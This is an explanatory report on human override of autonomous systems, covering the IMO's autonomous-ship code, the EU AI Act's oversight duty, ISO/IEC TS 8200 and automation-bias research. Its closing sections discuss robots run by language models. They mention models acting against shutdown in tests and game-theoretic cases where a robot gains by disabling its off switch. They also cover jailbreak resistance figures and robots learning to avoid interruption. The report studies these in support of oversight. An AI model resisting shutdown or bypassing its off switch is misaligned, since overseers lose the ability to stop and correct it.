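The code covers cargo ships under chapter I of the SOLAS convention, broadly those of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages, and the centres that operate them. It excludes warships, high-speed cargo craft and government ships on non-commercial service. A ship comes under the code only if it has autonomous or remotely operated technology that supplements or replaces the crew's work, and its flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. The code then applies function by function, so it can cover autonomous collision avoidance on a ship with a full crew.

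The software chapter applies to all software and has no equivalent of EASA's learning assurance. It calls for software to be transparent and explainable in "all decision-making processes". This is fairly easy for an autopilot that follows written rules, but hard for a neural network that recognises ships in camera images. Each flag state will have to decide what explanation is sufficient.

The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary, and its provisions are worded with "should" throughout. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), work on a binding version will start in 2028, with adoption expected by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group conceded that 2032 was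 ambitious but kept the 2030 target for adoption.

SOLAS remains binding in the meantime. If a flag state accepts an alternative to a SOLAS requirement, it records this on the ship's SOLAS certificates, which other governments must recognise. The new certificate for autonomous ships rests on a voluntary code, so other governments probably don't have to recognise it. The resolution adopting the code also allows governments to take additional safety measures in their own waters, and one state told the committee that it had the right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships. An owner could therefore hold a valid certificate and still have to persuade the authorities at each port to admit the ship.

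### From concept to certificate

The approval process has five steps, which can overlap: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. A hypothetical example is a container ship that sails between two countries with nobody on board, supervised from a centre ashore.

The applicant first writes a concept of operations, which describes the ship, its tasks and the people or software that will perform them. It includes the operational envelope, which sets out the whole ship's capabilities and limits, such as its route, the weather and traffic it can handle, and the areas with adequate communications. Each autonomous system has its own operational design domain. If fog makes the cameras unusable but the radar is still good enough, the cameras are outside their domain while the ship remains inside its envelope. IMO calls this a degraded state. If the radar fails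 too, the ship leaves its envelope and should enter a predefined fallback state, such as slowing down and holding its position, and contingency plans cover anything worse.

The applicant then assesses the risks, including foreseeable events that could affect several systems at once. The benchmark is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The code does not express that level as an accident rate, so the applicant and the flag state have to agree on the criteria.

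The test plan should cover unexpected inputs, system faults and fallback states. Simulation can support full-scale tests but not replace them. Remote operators should take part in realistic trials before the flag state certifies anything. For tests at sea, the flag state can issue provisional certificates limited to a stated period and area.

The flag state, or an organisation it recognises, issues a safety certificate after an initial survey of the ship's functions and its connection to each centre. An attached record lists the ship's limits, fallback states, division of tasks, departures from existing rules and approved centres. Annual, intermediate and renewal surveys follow the SOLAS cycle of up to five years. Major modifications need an additional survey, and the code's examples include software updates that may affect compatibility, security or stability. A retrained network could change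 how the ship avoids collisions without affecting any of these, so flag states would do well to add changes in behaviour to the list.

A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Each certificate records its own restrictions and the performance of the link. A centre running ten ships under three flags would hold ten certificates from three governments. If one government withdraws a certificate, it should review the others it has issued to that centre. But the code contains no instruction to warn the other two governments, whose ships may depend on the same faulty equipment.

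### What the override clauses require

The IMO defines override as taking over control of functions under autonomous or remote operation, so the term also covers a person on board taking over from a person ashore. The main clauses are as follows.

| Clause | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| 8.7.1 | Crew and remote operators can understand the system's outputs, supervise it, verify its decisions as appropriate, and intervene or override if required |
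| 8.7.2 | They are always able and prepared to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome of the task |
| 8.7.3 | A human master is responsible in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene |
| 8.7.4 | People have ample time and sufficient information to understand the situation and take control |
| 10.7 | The software lets them take over, adjust or override it in a time frame that minimises risk and disruption |
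| 16.5 | Navigation can be overridden from wherever people can control it, by means that are simple, independent of the controlled system and immediate |

The "ample time" in 8.7.4 is compatible with the immediate control in 16.5 because "ample time" applies to the person and immediate control applies to the equipment. Similarly, drivers taking over a car can have their hands on the wheel before they understand the road.

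Clause 16.5 is the strictest but also the narrowest, because it covers only navigation and a flag state can agree to waive its chapter, depending on the ship's concept of operations and functions. Clauses 8.7 and 10.7 apply to every ship under the code, but neither mentions independence. A remotely operated ballast system could therefore have an override that runs through the software it is supposed to override.

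It is also hard to make an override from ashore independent of the autonomous system. The master's command has to travel over the link and then reach the rudder and engine. If the autonomous navigation computer relays the command, the override fails when that computer freezes. An assessor could test for this by deliberately freezing the computer and checking whether the ship still responds. An emergency stop on a factory robot similarly has to work when the main controller has crashed.

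Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible for the ship at any moment. The incoming master should have enough time to become familiar with the ship and its situation before taking command. Only one location should be able to control the ship at a time, and both the ship and the centre should display which one it is. The handover should not interrupt control.

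Under the code, if anyone is on board, the master should be on board too. This rule protects crew and visiting technicians, but it is hard to reconcile with the chapter on search and rescue, under which a ship without a crew is expected to pick up survivors and give them a way to talk to the remote centre. The master cannot be on board in that case, and the code has no exception for it.

Ships should keep electronic logs for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct the ship's operation, including remote control and automated decisions. Flag states and accident investigators can request the logs. The clause does not list override attempts, but a record without them would hardly be complete. The 30-day minimum is short for a ship, because a voyage of 10,000 nautical miles at 13 knots takes 32 days. The log of a failed override on the first day could be deleted before the ship arrives.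 The EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep comparable records for a year.

### A lost link, several ships and a late alarm

Suppose the container ship is travelling at 15 knots when it loses contact with the centre. Another ship is approaching head-on at the same speed, 4 nautical miles away, so they will meet in eight minutes.

Under the code, the link should keep its full capacity after any single failure. Two satellite terminals would satisfy this if one broke, but a power fault or jamming could disable both. Unplugging one antenna tests only the backup, so both need to be cut to test whether the ship enters its fallback state. The code says the ship should enter that state when necessary, without endangering others, but does not specify how long it may wait for the link to return. A two-minute wait would use up a quarter of the available time, but with no wait, a brief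 dropout could make the ship slow down in a busy channel. Some delegations told the committee in May that the code did not sufficiently address connectivity and that communications networks needed their own oversight.

A centre supervising several ships can have too few people even when every link works. Suppose each ship needs an operator's full attention 5% of the time, independently of the other ships.

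| Ships per operator | Time per day when two or more need attention |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 minutes |
| 6 | 47 minutes |
| 10 | 2 hours 4 minutes |

Fog or a fault at the centre would affect many ships at once and make the overlap much worse, as the San Francisco power cut did for Waymo's remote helpers. The code calls for alerts sorted by ship, a way to pass them to another workstation, and a manning document for each ship. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the flag state "may" need to review the original assumptions. That review should be automatic because the overlap grows so quickly.

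An alarm can also come too late. In the head-on encounter, the ships close by half a nautical mile a minute. If the ship has to start turning when the other vessel is 1.5 miles away, an alarm at 6 miles gives the remote operator nine minutes, an alarm at 4 miles gives five, and an alarm at 2 miles gives one. The override could respond instantly in all three cases and satisfy clause 16.5. With one minute left, an operator who has been watching another ship would hardly have the "ample time" that 8.7.4 calls for, but an assessor has no numerical limit to fail the design against.

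The code calls for an alert when a critical system is about to leave its design domain. This helps with gradual changes such as worsening visibility, but not when a network misclassifies a small fishing boat as a wave and raises no alarm.

### Which thresholds the flag state sets

The 30-day minimum for logs is the only fixed time limit in the provisions on override, connectivity and records.

| Subject | What the code specifies | What the flag state has to decide |
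|---|---|---|
| Logs | At least 30 days | Whether to require longer |
| Master | One per ship at any time | How many ships one master may command |
| Link | Full capacity after one failure | Acceptable delay, and the length of outage that triggers the fallback state |
| Override | Immediate | The maximum delay in seconds, and how to test it |
| Taking over | Ample time | The minimum warning, and how to test operators |
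| Fallback state | Predefined and testable | How long the ship must be able to remain in it |

This flexibility is reasonable up to a point, since a ferry-sized vessel in a fjord and a bulk carrier in mid-ocean need different warning times. The flag state could still require each applicant to propose a warning time, justify it and demonstrate it in a trial. But some delegations pointed out that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to oversee such ships. Owners can also choose where to register their ships, which gives a government little reason to set stricter limits than other flag states.

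### Responsibility without the means to act

The legal scholar Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, describes the main risk as a "capability gap", in which a master is responsible for the ship but lacks the information, time, authority or equipment to control it. The law of the sea obliges flag states to exercise effective control over their ships and to require masters to help people in distress. Appointing a master ashore does not fulfil either duty if the ship cannot carry out the master's orders.

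The code attaches conditions to the master's appointment. The master should have the means to intervene, time to understand the situation before taking command, access to alerts at all times, and, under the company's safety procedures, overriding authority. Leite Neves da Luz considers this a start and wants evidence that it works in practice.

Making the master responsible "at all times" is hardest to justify when the link to the ship fails, because the master can do nothing until contact returns. In effect, the people who designed and approved the fallback state have already decided what the ship will do. It would be fairer to judge the master on choices made before the outage, such as sending the ship into an area with poor coverage, and to hold the designers and the company accountable for what the ship does during it. The code does not settle legal liability, so national courts may reach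 other conclusions.

Seafarers' organisations have concentrated on keeping the master's job manageable. The union Nautilus International argued throughout the negotiations for the rule requiring the master to be on board whenever anyone else is, according to its *Union gets results for seafarer safety at IMO committee* (2025). Whether one master may command several ships is still undecided. An IMO working group had supported the idea in principle, but Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a draft that lists the international transport workers' and shipmasters' federations among its sponsors, proposed leaving the question until after the voluntary code was in place. Negotiators deferred it, and the adopted text limits each ship to one master at a time but does not limit each master to one ship.

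The same draft would have required designers to consider whether too many systems would overburden remote operators. Under the final code, applicants instead describe how tasks are divided in a way that lets the flag state evaluate the operators' workload, but this is useful only if someone then sets a limit on that workload.

Classification societies, the companies that write technical rules for ships and often survey them on behalf of flag states, want more precise requirements. In *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships) (Revision 4)*, a position paper written before the code was adopted, their international association, IACS, called the lack of clear requirements the main obstacle to autonomous ships. It argued that nobody can clearly define the tests without specific requirements for hardware and software. IACS supports the voluntary code and is preparing recommendations on risk assessment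 and communications. These could supply some of the missing numbers, although IACS's members would also earn fees from the resulting surveys. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the classification society ABS, expects autonomous ships to keep relying on people on board or ashore and says regulators have a responsibility to provide strong oversight.

### What trials could measure

According to IMO, the second stage of Japan's MEGURI 2040 programme uses four vessels and two remote centres. Its trials could therefore show how operators cope with several ships. The results the programme publishes will determine how much regulators learn about override.

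Suppose a container ship with a crew on board operates autonomously for 99% of a 40-hour voyage and makes 100 collision-avoidance manoeuvres by itself without a collision. Under the zero-failure rule, that record is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3% per manoeuvre. The remaining 1%, about 24 minutes, would matter more for assessing human override. A regulator would want to know why the crew took control, how much warning they had and whether they could have done the same from shore.

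IMO wants governments to collect such evidence in an "experience-building phase" before it writes the binding code. The committee agreed to this phase in May but ran out of time to design it. Its next session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). The draft instructions for that session call for a framework, a reporting template, specifications for a shared database, and detailed requests to the IMO bodies that will review the code.

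Some delegations want reports to follow a standard template, while others worry about the burden on countries with small maritime administrations. Leite Neves da Luz recommends testing command transfers, poor connections, competing alerts and overrides under time pressure, and argues that near misses may reveal more than routine voyages. A short form could record each override attempt, the time from the alarm to effective control, the number of other ships the operator was supervising, and the outcome. IMO could then use data from enough voyages to replace "ample time" with a number of minutes for each kind of operation.

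## The EU AI Act's oversight duty and the ISO standard on controllability

Regulators of aircraft, cars and ships have each written their own override rules, but two texts from 2024 try to cover AI in general, and neither sets a maximum time for a person to take control. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee any AI system the Act classes as high-risk. ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international technical specification, describes what makes an AI system controllable.

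Article 14 will apply directly to lifts, so a lift is a convenient example. Suppose a neural network in a hospital lift uses camera images of the doorway to determine when the doors may close. When a technician switches the network off, a conventional light curtain takes over.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, requires the provider of an AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the machine, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the machine, here the hospital) to implement, or do both. The people assigned to oversight must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

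| Ability | In the hospital lift |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | The technician knows that the network performs badly in dim light |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | The technician does not treat "doorway clear" as proof |
| Interpret the output correctly | The technician can tell "nobody detected" from "no image" |
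| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The technician switches to the light curtain |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The technician stops the lift at a landing with the doors open |

The provider has to decide what the safe state is before designing the stop. For example, a button that stops a lift between floors would not be enough if there were smoke in the shaft.

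Article 14 gives these abilities to the technician, who may be in the basement when the doors close on a patient's arm. The patient has to rely on other lift safety rules to require a button within reach. The hospital also has duties, including suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise, as VDE, a German engineering association, explains in its guidance on medical AI.

The provider has to enable oversight, but Article 14 does not specify how often or how quickly the overseer must succeed. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the resulting choice between checklists and experiments with users. Checklists are cheap but may not show whether oversight works, while experiments are expensive and their results depend on the context. An assessor with a checklist would confirm that the lift's manual warns about automation bias, whereas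 an experimenter would give technicians a display that wrongly showed "doorway clear" and count how many noticed the error.

### Which machines the Act covers

An AI system in a physical product is high-risk if the product must undergo third-party assessment under a law listed in the Act's Annex I and the system is either a safety component of the product or the product itself. Article 14 applies directly to products under Section A of the annex, which include lifts, cable cars, toys, recreational boats and medical devices. Article 14 would therefore normally apply to an insulin pump with a learned controller.

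Section B covers cars, aviation, railways and marine equipment. Article 14 does not apply directly to these products. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under each sector's own law, as with EASA's proposal for aircraft.

These sectors already have approval authorities and international agreements, and a second assessment could conflict with the first. For example, the EU must accept a car approved elsewhere under UN Regulation 157, so it could hardly demand an additional European test of the same handover. A general requirement to "halt" also makes little sense for an aircraft in flight. But the phrase "take into account" gives the Commission a good deal of discretion over how much of Article 14 to include in the final rules.

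The Digital Omnibus of July 2026, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved machinery to Section B and postponed the main dates because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| AI systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Lifts, medical devices and other Section A products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
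| Machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |

Models already on the market are largely exempt. If the lift manufacturer lawfully sells a single unit before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting Article 14 until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies redesigning existing products, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether retraining the network counts as a significant change.

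The Omnibus also partly answers the trade unions' worry that companies could avoid the rules by describing a safety function as user assistance. Under a new paragraph in Article 6, an AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if the exclusion for assistance and convenience would otherwise cover it. The lift's network would therefore count as a safety component even if the manufacturer advertised it as a way to shorten waiting times.

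Medical devices remain in Section A for now, but the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where the Act's requirements can be limited because existing product laws give equivalent protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices to Section B, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in November that the European Parliament would vote on the device reforms in December, but the Council must also agree. If the move goes ahead, Article 14 will apply directly to few of the machines that can kill someone within seconds or hours.

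### What manufacturers can show before the standards are ready

Manufacturers usually show that their products comply with EU product law by following harmonised standards, which translate legal requirements into technical ones. Authorities then presume that the product complies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard has this effect only after the Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

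The AI standards are late, and their deadline has moved from April 2025 to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). To save time, the European standards bodies decided to skip the final vote on a standard if its public enquiry is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this step exceptional and temporary. By July 2026 the bodies had published a standard on quality management, but those on risk management, logging and human oversight were still drafts, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a summary from Luxembourg. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the quality management standard covers a company's procedures, not the stop control on a particular lift.

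The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, looks more useful. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses on reaction time, overloaded supervisors, testing for automation bias, and cases where it is technically impossible for a person to intervene in real time. It distinguishes continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and review after the event. Only the first two could help someone caught in the lift doors. The German enquiry closed on 7 October 2026, as DIN notes, and the text may still change.

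Without a harmonised standard, the lift manufacturer can still submit its own evidence. It could list each situation in which a person must intervene, state the time available, and provide results from stop tests and trials with technicians. But each assessor has to decide what evidence is sufficient.

Assessors also need the right expertise. The Omnibus lets some of the bodies that already assess Section A products also check AI requirements, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The designation will specify the kinds of AI they can assess, with separate codes for systems that process images and systems that learn from their environment.

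### How TS 8200 breaks control into parts

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) sets two conditions for control. The system must give a controller enough information about its state to act on, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state. The controller may be an authorised person or another external agent, such as a runtime monitor. A machine could therefore be controllable under TS 8200 even if no human could stop it. The specification describes controllability only as a technical prerequisite for human oversight.

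The lift's relevant state includes its floor, speed and door position, and whether the camera is working. TS 8200 treats every uncertain state as unsafe. If the camera fails and the display still shows "doorway clear", the lift is in an unsafe state even when nobody is in the doorway.

TS 8200 also separates safety from correct operation. A lift that will not leave the ground floor has failed but is safe. MCAS endangered the 737 MAX by operating as designed. With deep learning, designers cannot determine every output in advance, so some states may remain unidentified. The lift's designer can limit this problem by defining the safe state in terms of the doors and motor, which have few states, instead of the neural network.

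**Control points** are the places where a controller can act on the system, such as a switch, a software function or a signal receiver. The lift might have a door button, a stop switch, a firefighters' key switch and a remote link for the maintenance company. A firefighter needs only some of these, and TS 8200 uses the term "span of control" for the subset used for a particular purpose.

In a transfer of control, one controller releases the control points and another takes them over. For example, when a firefighter turns the key in a lift, the automatic control should stop accepting calls, bring the lift to the ground floor and confirm that the firefighter is in charge. The transfer is incomplete if the maintenance company can still send the lift to another floor.

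TS 8200 counts time, energy, other resources and effects on the surroundings as costs. If the lift is 30 metres up and travels at 1.5 metres per second, it needs 20 seconds to reach the ground floor, plus perhaps 8 to stop, reverse and open its doors. Cutting the power would stop it within a second or two but could leave passengers between floors until a technician arrived half an hour later, so the faster override could be by far the more costly.

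TS 8200 provides for functional and non-functional tests to verify controllability, followed by validation, which can include a retrospective check. A functional test would be to turn the key while the lift is rising, while it is descending and while its doors are closing. A non-functional test would measure how long each transfer of control takes. The testers should repeat both with the network's computer frozen and the remote link cut, because TS 8200 defines an "out of control state" as one in which a system cannot receive or carry out instructions. For validation, firefighters who had never used the lift could try to take control of it. A year later, the manufacturer could check the logs for real attempts that failed.

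This gives a test plan a better structure than Article 14 does, but TS 8200 has no pass mark for takeover time. According to its introduction, a transfer should ideally stay within "reasonable" limits of time, space, energy and complexity. TS 8200 is also not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption that a product complies with the AI Act.

### How well people catch a machine's errors

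Article 14 and TS 8200 can give the technician the means to intervene, but the technician still has to notice that the network is wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that normally announced important events but missed six of them. Both groups had accurate gauges, but students with the aid responded correctly to only 59% of those six events, compared with 97% for students without it.

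The students with the aid missed about 14 times as many events. Relying on a machine may make people much worse at catching errors, which is a reason not to treat their failures as independent of the machine's.

Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The most experienced group classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80% and 20%.

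A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, is a closer test of Article 14's focus on awareness. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Half received correct advice from a language model on six written cases and scored 85%. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored 73%. The training may have reduced the effect of the errors but did not eliminate it. The trial had no untrained group for comparison.

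Supervisors may also fail to correct a consistent bias. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one.

Long-term use of AI may weaken the skills people need to override it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after doctors there began using AI for other patients. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so changes in workload or patients could explain some of the decline.

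Despite these results, supervision can still be useful in some cases. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but the combination tended to help where people were better than the AI at the task. A technician can probably judge whether a stretcher is in the doorway better than a network that is producing unreliable output, but may be little help in judging whether the network's error rate has risen from 1% to 2%.

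Nearly all this evidence comes from screens and written cases, so it is a weak guide to how quickly someone would stop a moving machine. It still casts doubt on a rule that relies on awareness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law pays too little attention to how design and working conditions cause the bias, and that its awareness requirement would be hard to enforce. It proposes that harmonised standards refer to current research and hold providers and deployers accountable.

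### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Ben Green of the University of Michigan raises a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argues that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. He also argues that the policies do harm, because officials can justify a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person supervising it, who then takes the blame when it fails. Green proposes that an agency first show that the algorithm is appropriate and that experiments support the proposed form of oversight. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve it.

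Johannes Walter of the ZEW economic research centre, quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complained that too many people see oversight as "a panacea".

The best reply is that Green studied government decisions, such as predictions about whether a defendant will reoffend. An official may have little information beyond the score and may not learn the right answer for years. Someone who sees lift doors closing on a stretcher has direct evidence that the network is wrong and can safely hold the doors open. Even in government, people sometimes catch errors when they have information of their own. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania were less likely to follow a recommendation when a technical fault had made the risk score wrong.

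Defenders of Article 14 can add that removing the technician's stop switch would not improve the network, and that oversight is only one of several requirements. The Act also requires risk management, accuracy and robustness, and it presents oversight as particularly relevant to the risks that remain despite those other requirements.

This reply is convincing when a supervisor can see directly whether the machine needs to be stopped, but much weaker when they see only what the machine displays. Green's concern also applies outside government offices, as Boeing's reliance on the 737 MAX pilots showed.

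Regulators could adopt Green's demand for evidence and still keep oversight by letting a manufacturer count on an override only as far as trials support it. If 30 technicians all stopped the lift in time, the zero-failure rule would support a claim that fewer than about one in ten would fail. The manufacturer would have to provide the remaining safety by other means, such as a light curtain that is always on.

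## Robots run by general-purpose AI models

A trial in which 30 technicians each try to stop a lift tests only the technicians' performance, because the neural network watching the doorway has no representation of the stop switch. The other controllers described so far also take no account of being stopped. MCAS worked against the pilots, but it followed a fixed rule that did not depend on the cutout switches. Language models, however, learn from text that discusses switches, tests and shutdowns, so a robot that plans with one could treat being stopped as an obstacle to its task. Some models have acted against shutdown in tests.

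### From an instruction to a movement

Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, is a current example. It uses two main models. A reasoning model takes in video, sound and instructions, plans the steps and calls other software to carry them out. A vision-language-action model then turns camera images and the instruction into motor commands. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid, Apollo 2, that was told to put a watering can into a bin on a bottom shelf. The robot walked to a table, picked up the can and carried it to the shelf.

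In November the company released a newer action model, Gemini Robotics 2.5. Apollo 2 used it in a trial with Mercedes-Benz to pick metal brackets out of bulk bins and sort them for the production line. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). The company did not disclose the number of attempts, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). A failure may mean only a misplaced bracket, so the success rate is little evidence that the robot is safe or unsafe.

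Google DeepMind has also published safety tests, including ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the reasoning model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and automatically resumed work once the area was clear. Resuming automatically is convenient, but it requires the model to judge correctly both when a person arrives and when they have left.

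Another test covers jailbreaks, which are instructions worded to get around a model's safety training. The company reported 99.5% resistance for the Gemini 4 Argon model, against 82% for the July reasoning model. The two news reports differ on whether these scores come from the company's new public benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak. At 99.5% resistance, someone who made 140 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

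The reasoning model supervises the action model much as a runtime monitor would, but it is not a simple component, and a blocked camera could mislead both models. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits using it in safety-critical applications, including those where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. The card for a smaller action model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), recommends adding low-level controllers and hardware-specific safety mechanisms. A robot manufacturer would therefore still need something like a conventional scanner to protect people nearby.

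### Why the operational design domain is hard to write down

The designer of a lane-keeping system can list the road types, speeds and weather it is designed for. A household robot that accepts spoken instructions also needs limits on what people may ask it to do. Combining 200 objects, 50 places and 20 actions gives 200,000 possible instructions, without accounting for children, pets or what the robot is holding. The hazard often comes from the combination of object and place, such as a full watering can on top of a power strip.

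Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) calls the common-sense constraints of working around people "innumerable". Google DeepMind built a benchmark partly from records of real injuries. Such records are a sensible starting point, but they may omit accidents that only a robot would cause.

A developer could instead rely on the model to recognise hazards as they arise, but a model may describe a hazard correctly and then ignore it when it acts. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites an agent that reasoned explicitly about obstacles and then produced plans that ignored them, and an evaluation in which real-robot tests were halted after a model's unsafe actions damaged the hardware. In a 2024 benchmark, the most cautious of nine agents using GPT-4 rejected only 10% of detailed hazardous household tasks, though newer models may well do better.

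*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested twelve vision-language models in two ways that certifiers could copy. It put the models in control of a simulated robot and gave them hazardous household instructions without mentioning safety. Separately, it asked them to judge whether each instruction was risky. An assessor who ran only the second test would learn how well a model judges risk when asked, but not how it would act when controlling a robot.

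A manufacturer can avoid much of this difficulty by certifying one use of the robot instead of the model. For example, an assessor can check the task of moving specified brackets from specified bins to specified containers inside a fence, provided separate software rejects every other instruction. The customer then gives up much of the flexibility that made a general-purpose model attractive.

### The off-switch game

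*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch working. In the game, the robot can act at once and disable the switch, turn itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The robot's goal is to do what the person wants, but it is uncertain what that is.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Turning itself off yields 0. Acting at once yields

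0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the robot defers to a person who always decides correctly, the person permits the good action and stops the bad one, which yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by keeping the switch because the person's decision contains information the robot lacks.

Now suppose the person decides wrongly at rate e, in both directions. Deferring then yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

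This equals 2 when e = 0.4, so a robot has no incentive to defer to anyone who errs more than 40% of the time. The aided students in Skitka and colleagues' experiment had a 41% miss rate, so a robot would have no incentive to defer to them if their false-alarm rate were also 41%.

The limit also depends on how confident the robot is. If the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, deferring helps only if the person's error rate, e, is below 1 − p. A robot that is 99% sure therefore gains from deferring only to a person who errs less than 1% of the time. A robot that is completely sure never gains, and it avoids a loss only if the person never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should make machines suitably uncertain about their objectives. However, according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too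 uncertain defers so readily that it is of little use.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when a robot and a person each see only part of the situation, the robot can gain by disabling its off switch even if the person is perfectly rational. In the following example, the four cases are equally likely and neither side can tell the other what it has seen.

| Value of the action | Person sees a green light | Person sees a red light |
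|---|---|---|
| Robot sees box A | +10 | −2 |
| Robot sees box B | −10 | +6 |

With box B, the person should stop the robot on green and let it continue on red. But the person cannot see the box, and the same rule applied to box A would block the +10 and permit the −2. Their best joint plan is for the robot to act without asking when it sees box A, which yields 4 on average, and to wait when it sees box B, which yields 3. If the robot could show the person which box it had seen, waiting with box A would yield 5 and the robot would have no reason to bypass the switch. Displaying what the robot has detected can therefore help the operator and also affect the robot's incentive to defer.

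The game describes incentives, not how any particular product behaves. Developers do not normally build language models to calculate expected values over a person's preferences, so a certifier could not use e = 0.4 as a limit for a real robot.

### Learning from being stopped

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a different problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). If people keep stopping a robot in one place during reinforcement learning, it may learn from the lost reward to avoid the place or the people. Orseau and Armstrong wanted a system that neither seeks nor avoids interruption. They define a system as safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates this definition.

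Some learning methods already come close to preventing robots from learning to avoid human override. Suppose a delivery robot can go through a doorway for a reward of 10 or take a detour for a reward of 7, and people stop it at the doorway half the time, which earns it nothing. Sarsa learns from the actions the robot actually takes, including the forced stops, so it values the doorway at about 5 and the robot chooses the detour. Q-learning values each position by the best action available there, so it keeps the doorway at 10 and the robot continues to go where people can stop it.

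The result holds only if Q-learning explores its options sufficiently, and *Enter the Matrix* (2017) notes that the method works only if engineers relax an added parameter slowly enough. The interruption also has to replace the robot's action with another one, as *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains. If an emergency stop merely cuts the power, it might leave a record that the robot commanded "walk" and did not move, and even Q-learning could learn from this that the doorway is a dead end. Engineers would have to label or remove such records before training.

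The result also applies poorly to language models. Developers commonly use policy-gradient methods for the reinforcement learning stage of training, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists these among the methods that are not safely interruptible without changes. More importantly, a model that has never been interrupted can still infer from its general knowledge that a stopped robot does not finish its task.

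### Tests that a model can recognise

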